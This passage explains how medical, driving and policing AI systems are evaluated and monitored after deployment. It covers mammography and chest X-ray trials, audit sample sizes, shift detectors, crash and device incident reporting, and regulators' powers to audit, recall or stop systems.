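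The trial gives strong evidence that, at these sites, this product could replace many second readings without a large increase in missed cancers. It does not show how many women benefited from the extra diagnoses. Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra tumours would presumably have been found at a later screening, more than two years later, or never. Finding a tumour that would never have caused harm is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes a woman to unnecessary treatment. It also raises the measured sensitivity as much as finding a deadly tumour does.

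Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets the many small invasive tumours as a sign of real benefit. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

It is also unclear how well the results carry over to other countries and products. American programmes mostly use one reader, so they have no second reading to cut. Non-randomised studies cited in the same European paper found 17% and 18% more cancers with AI, which suggests that the benefit is not unique to Sweden. But the Swiss results show that a good model can fail on an unfamiliar machine.

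The software has also changed since the trial, which used version 1.7. A study compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a mammography model on Norwegian images. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to no more of the interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). This looks like an improvement, but it would also change which women get a second reader under the Swedish rule.

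### Faster reports, but no faster diagnoses

A British trial of AI for chest X-rays had a disappointing result even though the AI sped up the step it was meant to. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied 93,326 X-rays that family doctors had requested at five NHS trusts in England. On randomly chosen days, software called qXR moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. On the other days, radiologists could see the AI's findings, but the queue stayed in its usual order.

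| Median time from X-ray | AI reordered the queue | Usual order |
|---|---|---|
| To the X-ray report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| To a CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. The AI saved about 13 hours at the start of a process that took more than six weeks, and patients then joined the same queue for a CT scan. Woznitza and colleagues think the hospitals lacked the capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the next tests. In an earlier study, radiographers reported X-rays while the patient was still there and sent patients with suspicious X-rays for a CT scan the same day. That cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32. In the AI trial, only 172 patients had a same-day scan.

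Radiologists had the AI's findings in both groups, so the trial does not show that the AI was useless for reading X-rays. The evidence on that question is mixed. The AI and the radiologist's report disagreed on 30% of X-rays, and experts who reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements found nothing to act on in 81%. However, 53 of the 558 lung cancers were in patients whose X-ray the AI had classified as abnormal and the radiologist as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 when both had classified the X-ray as abnormal. The researchers know of only a few clear mistakes by radiologists among these cases. Investigating every X-ray the AI flagged might have found some of the cancers sooner, but it would also have led to thousands of needless tests.

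### Monitoring when the right answers arrive late

A model that passes a trial can still get worse later. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites an analysis in which performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields. The paper warns that this figure is not an estimate for medical products.

The most direct way to monitor a model is to count its errors, but operators may not learn the right answers for years. A screening programme learns about interval cancers up to two years after the mammogram, and a police force may never learn that a wanted person walked past its camera. Operators therefore also watch for signs of problems that appear sooner.

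The simplest measure to monitor is how often the system runs. At the Mayo Clinic, the weekly number of runs for two algorithms fell to zero. In one case, somebody had changed the name of a type of scan, so the routing software no longer recognised it. In the other, changes to the computer systems had broken the connection, and the hospital retired the model because it already had an alternative.

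The share of cases that a model flags is another early sign of a problem. During the first two weeks in London, Google's model flagged about 440 of 3,678 women, enough to show that something was wrong. At the rate for the whole study, screening would have found cancer in only about 29 of the 3,678, too few to measure a modest change in sensitivity. But the share flagged also varied a lot from week to week, so a small drift would have been hard to see.

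Operators can also track how often people disagree with the model. A sudden rise suggests that the model, the patients or the staff have changed. A low rate is less informative, because automation bias can make reviewers agree with wrong answers. The model's average confidence can also mislead, because a model can become more confident in its mistakes at a new hospital.

### How many cases to audit

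The most reliable check is to have experts examine a random sample of cases. The sample must include cases that the model did not flag, or it will reveal no false negatives. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that an AI has classified as normal.

Suppose a model's error rate is normally 2%, and a hospital wants to detect a rise to 4%. In a sample of n cases, the measured error rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true error rate. The standard deviation is 0.140/√n when p is 2% and 0.196/√n when p is 4%.

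The hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, so it sets the alarm 1.645 standard deviations above 2%. It also wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, so the alarm must be 0.842 standard deviations below 4%. The two distances have to fit into the gap of 0.02:

(1.645 × 0.140 + 0.842 × 0.196) / √n = 0.02

This gives n ≈ 390. Errors come in whole numbers, so the hospital needs slightly more cases in practice. With 500 cases, it would expect 10 errors at the normal rate and 20 at the doubled rate. If it raised the alarm at 16 or more errors, it would have about a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 85% chance of detecting the rise.

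A hospital that repeated this audit every month would have nearly a 50% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It could reduce that chance by setting a higher count for the alarm, but it would then miss more real changes.

Detecting rarer errors takes much larger samples. By the same formula, a programme would need about 5,000 women to notice a doubling of interval cancers from 1.6 to 3.2 per 1,000, and it would have to wait two years for the last results. Auditing every subgroup would multiply the required sample again.

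### What shift detectors catch and miss

Some monitoring software compares new images with old ones, so it doesn't need the correct answer for each image. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of the methods the Mayo Clinic uses, finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a measurement, such as brightness, in the old and new images. If 40% of the old images and 65% of the new ones are darker than a certain level, the gap is at least 0.25.

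With a large set of old images and 100 new ones, a gap above about 0.14 would arise by chance only 5% of the time. With 16 new images, the gap would have to exceed about 0.33, so only a big change would trigger an alarm. With 10,000, a gap of 0.014 would be enough, so the software could raise alarms over changes that don't affect accuracy.

Almansour and Tonguz tested such detectors on the aerial photos from new sources that had reduced their networks' accuracy. Some detectors compared groups of 16, 32 or 64 photos with the old ones, and generally did better with larger groups. The Cramér–von Mises detector was reliable even with 16 photos, while one based on the Hellinger distance missed most changes in small groups. The results also varied with the network and the source.

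Other detectors judged each photo separately. Six had AUCs from 0.71 to 0.77. When set to catch 95% of the photos from the new source, they would also have flagged at least 83% of the familiar ones. They took a few milliseconds at most, which is fast enough for a drone, but alarms on nearly every photo are of little use. Detectors that work on groups of photos cannot give a result until enough photos have arrived.

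The experiment was easier than real monitoring in one respect, because every photo in a shifted group came from the new source. A gradual change, in which one new photo in ten looks different, would be harder to detect. The main measure for groups also counted only how often the detectors flagged a real shift, not how often they raised false alarms.

A shift detector looks for changes in the images, so even a perfect one would not measure errors. It would flag a new camera that changed every image, even if accuracy stayed the same. It could also miss errors caused by a change like Wales's new speed limit, because the images can stay the same. An alarm is therefore a reason to audit some cases, but it doesn't prove that the model has become worse.

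### Crash reports and recalls

One operator monitoring its own systems can miss a fault that is rare at each site but common across thousands of cars or clinics. Regulators try to collect these cases by requiring companies to report them. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of impact. It loosened the order in 2025, so companies no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash just because a car needed towing.

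The reports are useful for finding patterns but poor for comparing companies. A manufacturer whose cars send it data after every crash will have more reports than one that learns about crashes from customers. The reports also do not include how many miles the systems drove without crashing.

Companies can leave important facts out of their crash reports. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, did not mention the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty.

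When a manufacturer finds a safety defect, American law requires it to tell NHTSA and fix the cars for free. For a software fault, the recall may be an update that the car downloads overnight. These quick updates may not fix the fault, as Waymo's school-bus recall showed. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 because its Autopilot software did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Four months later, NHTSA opened a review of the update after finding 20 crashes in cars that had received it.

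### Medical reports and updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries.

Incident reporting works better for a broken pump than for an imaging model. Suppose an AI contributes to 100 missed cancers. For the regulator to hear of each one, somebody has to diagnose the cancer later, look back at the old scan, realise that the AI played a part and file a report. If each of these four steps happened half the time, the regulator would hear of only about six cases. The paper on autonomous X-ray reporting therefore considers incident reports insufficient and also recommends regular audits.

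Public collections such as the AI Incident Database fill some gaps because anyone can submit a case, even if no regulator is responsible for it. But they rely heavily on news coverage, which favours dramatic failures. An arrest at gunpoint over a bag of crisps is much more likely to appear in them than a model that misses slightly more tumours on one brand of scanner.

After finding a fault, a company may want to retrain an approved model, but the new version could introduce other errors. The FDA can approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the original device. The plan describes which changes the company intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. The company can then make those changes without a new application. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, advises developers to find the cause of a decline in performance before changing the model,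 and then to repeat all the pre-release tests.

The plan speeds up corrections, but its safety depends on how strict the promised tests are. A new version can perform better on average but worse on a hospital's own scanner, which is a good reason to repeat the local acceptance test.

### Police audits and the power to stop a system

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, audits police use of face recognition. Its August 2026 report covered five forces in England and Wales. According to Winson, in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, the ICO found inconsistent compliance and made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part. Forces needed clearer senior oversight, better training, and better records of where images came from and who received them. They also needed to check accuracy, reduce the risk of bias, and keep images for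 searches no longer than necessary.

Audit results differed between forces. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the ICO found a "reasonable" level of assurance at Leicestershire Police, which has searched stored images since 2015 but had not used live cameras. The ICO wants every force to test routinely for bias, including bias from the choice of people on a watchlist. The audits assess how well a force manages the technology and its data, so a good result does not mean a low error rate.

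Unlike an audit recommendation, an ICO enforcement notice can force an organisation to stop using personal data in a certain way. In 2024 the ICO ordered the company Serco Leisure to stop using face recognition and fingerprints to check the attendance of more than 2,000 employees.

Other regulators have similar powers over the products they oversee. The FDA can order a recall if a device is likely to cause serious harm or death. NHTSA can order one for a safety defect, though the manufacturer can challenge the order in court. Both agencies usually rely on companies to act first, and they need evidence of a defect, which takes time to gather when few errors are discovered.

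The organisation that uses a model can usually stop it much faster. Essex Police paused its live cameras before the ICO's audit. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that laboratories set warning and stop thresholds in advance and keep a plan for returning to the previous version. In the audit of 500 cases, for example, 16 errors could trigger an investigation and 25 an immediate suspension. Agreeing on these numbers beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad result once staff depend on the system. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI in use, found few studies of how hospitals monitor, change and retire their models, so there is little evidence on how often organisations take these steps.
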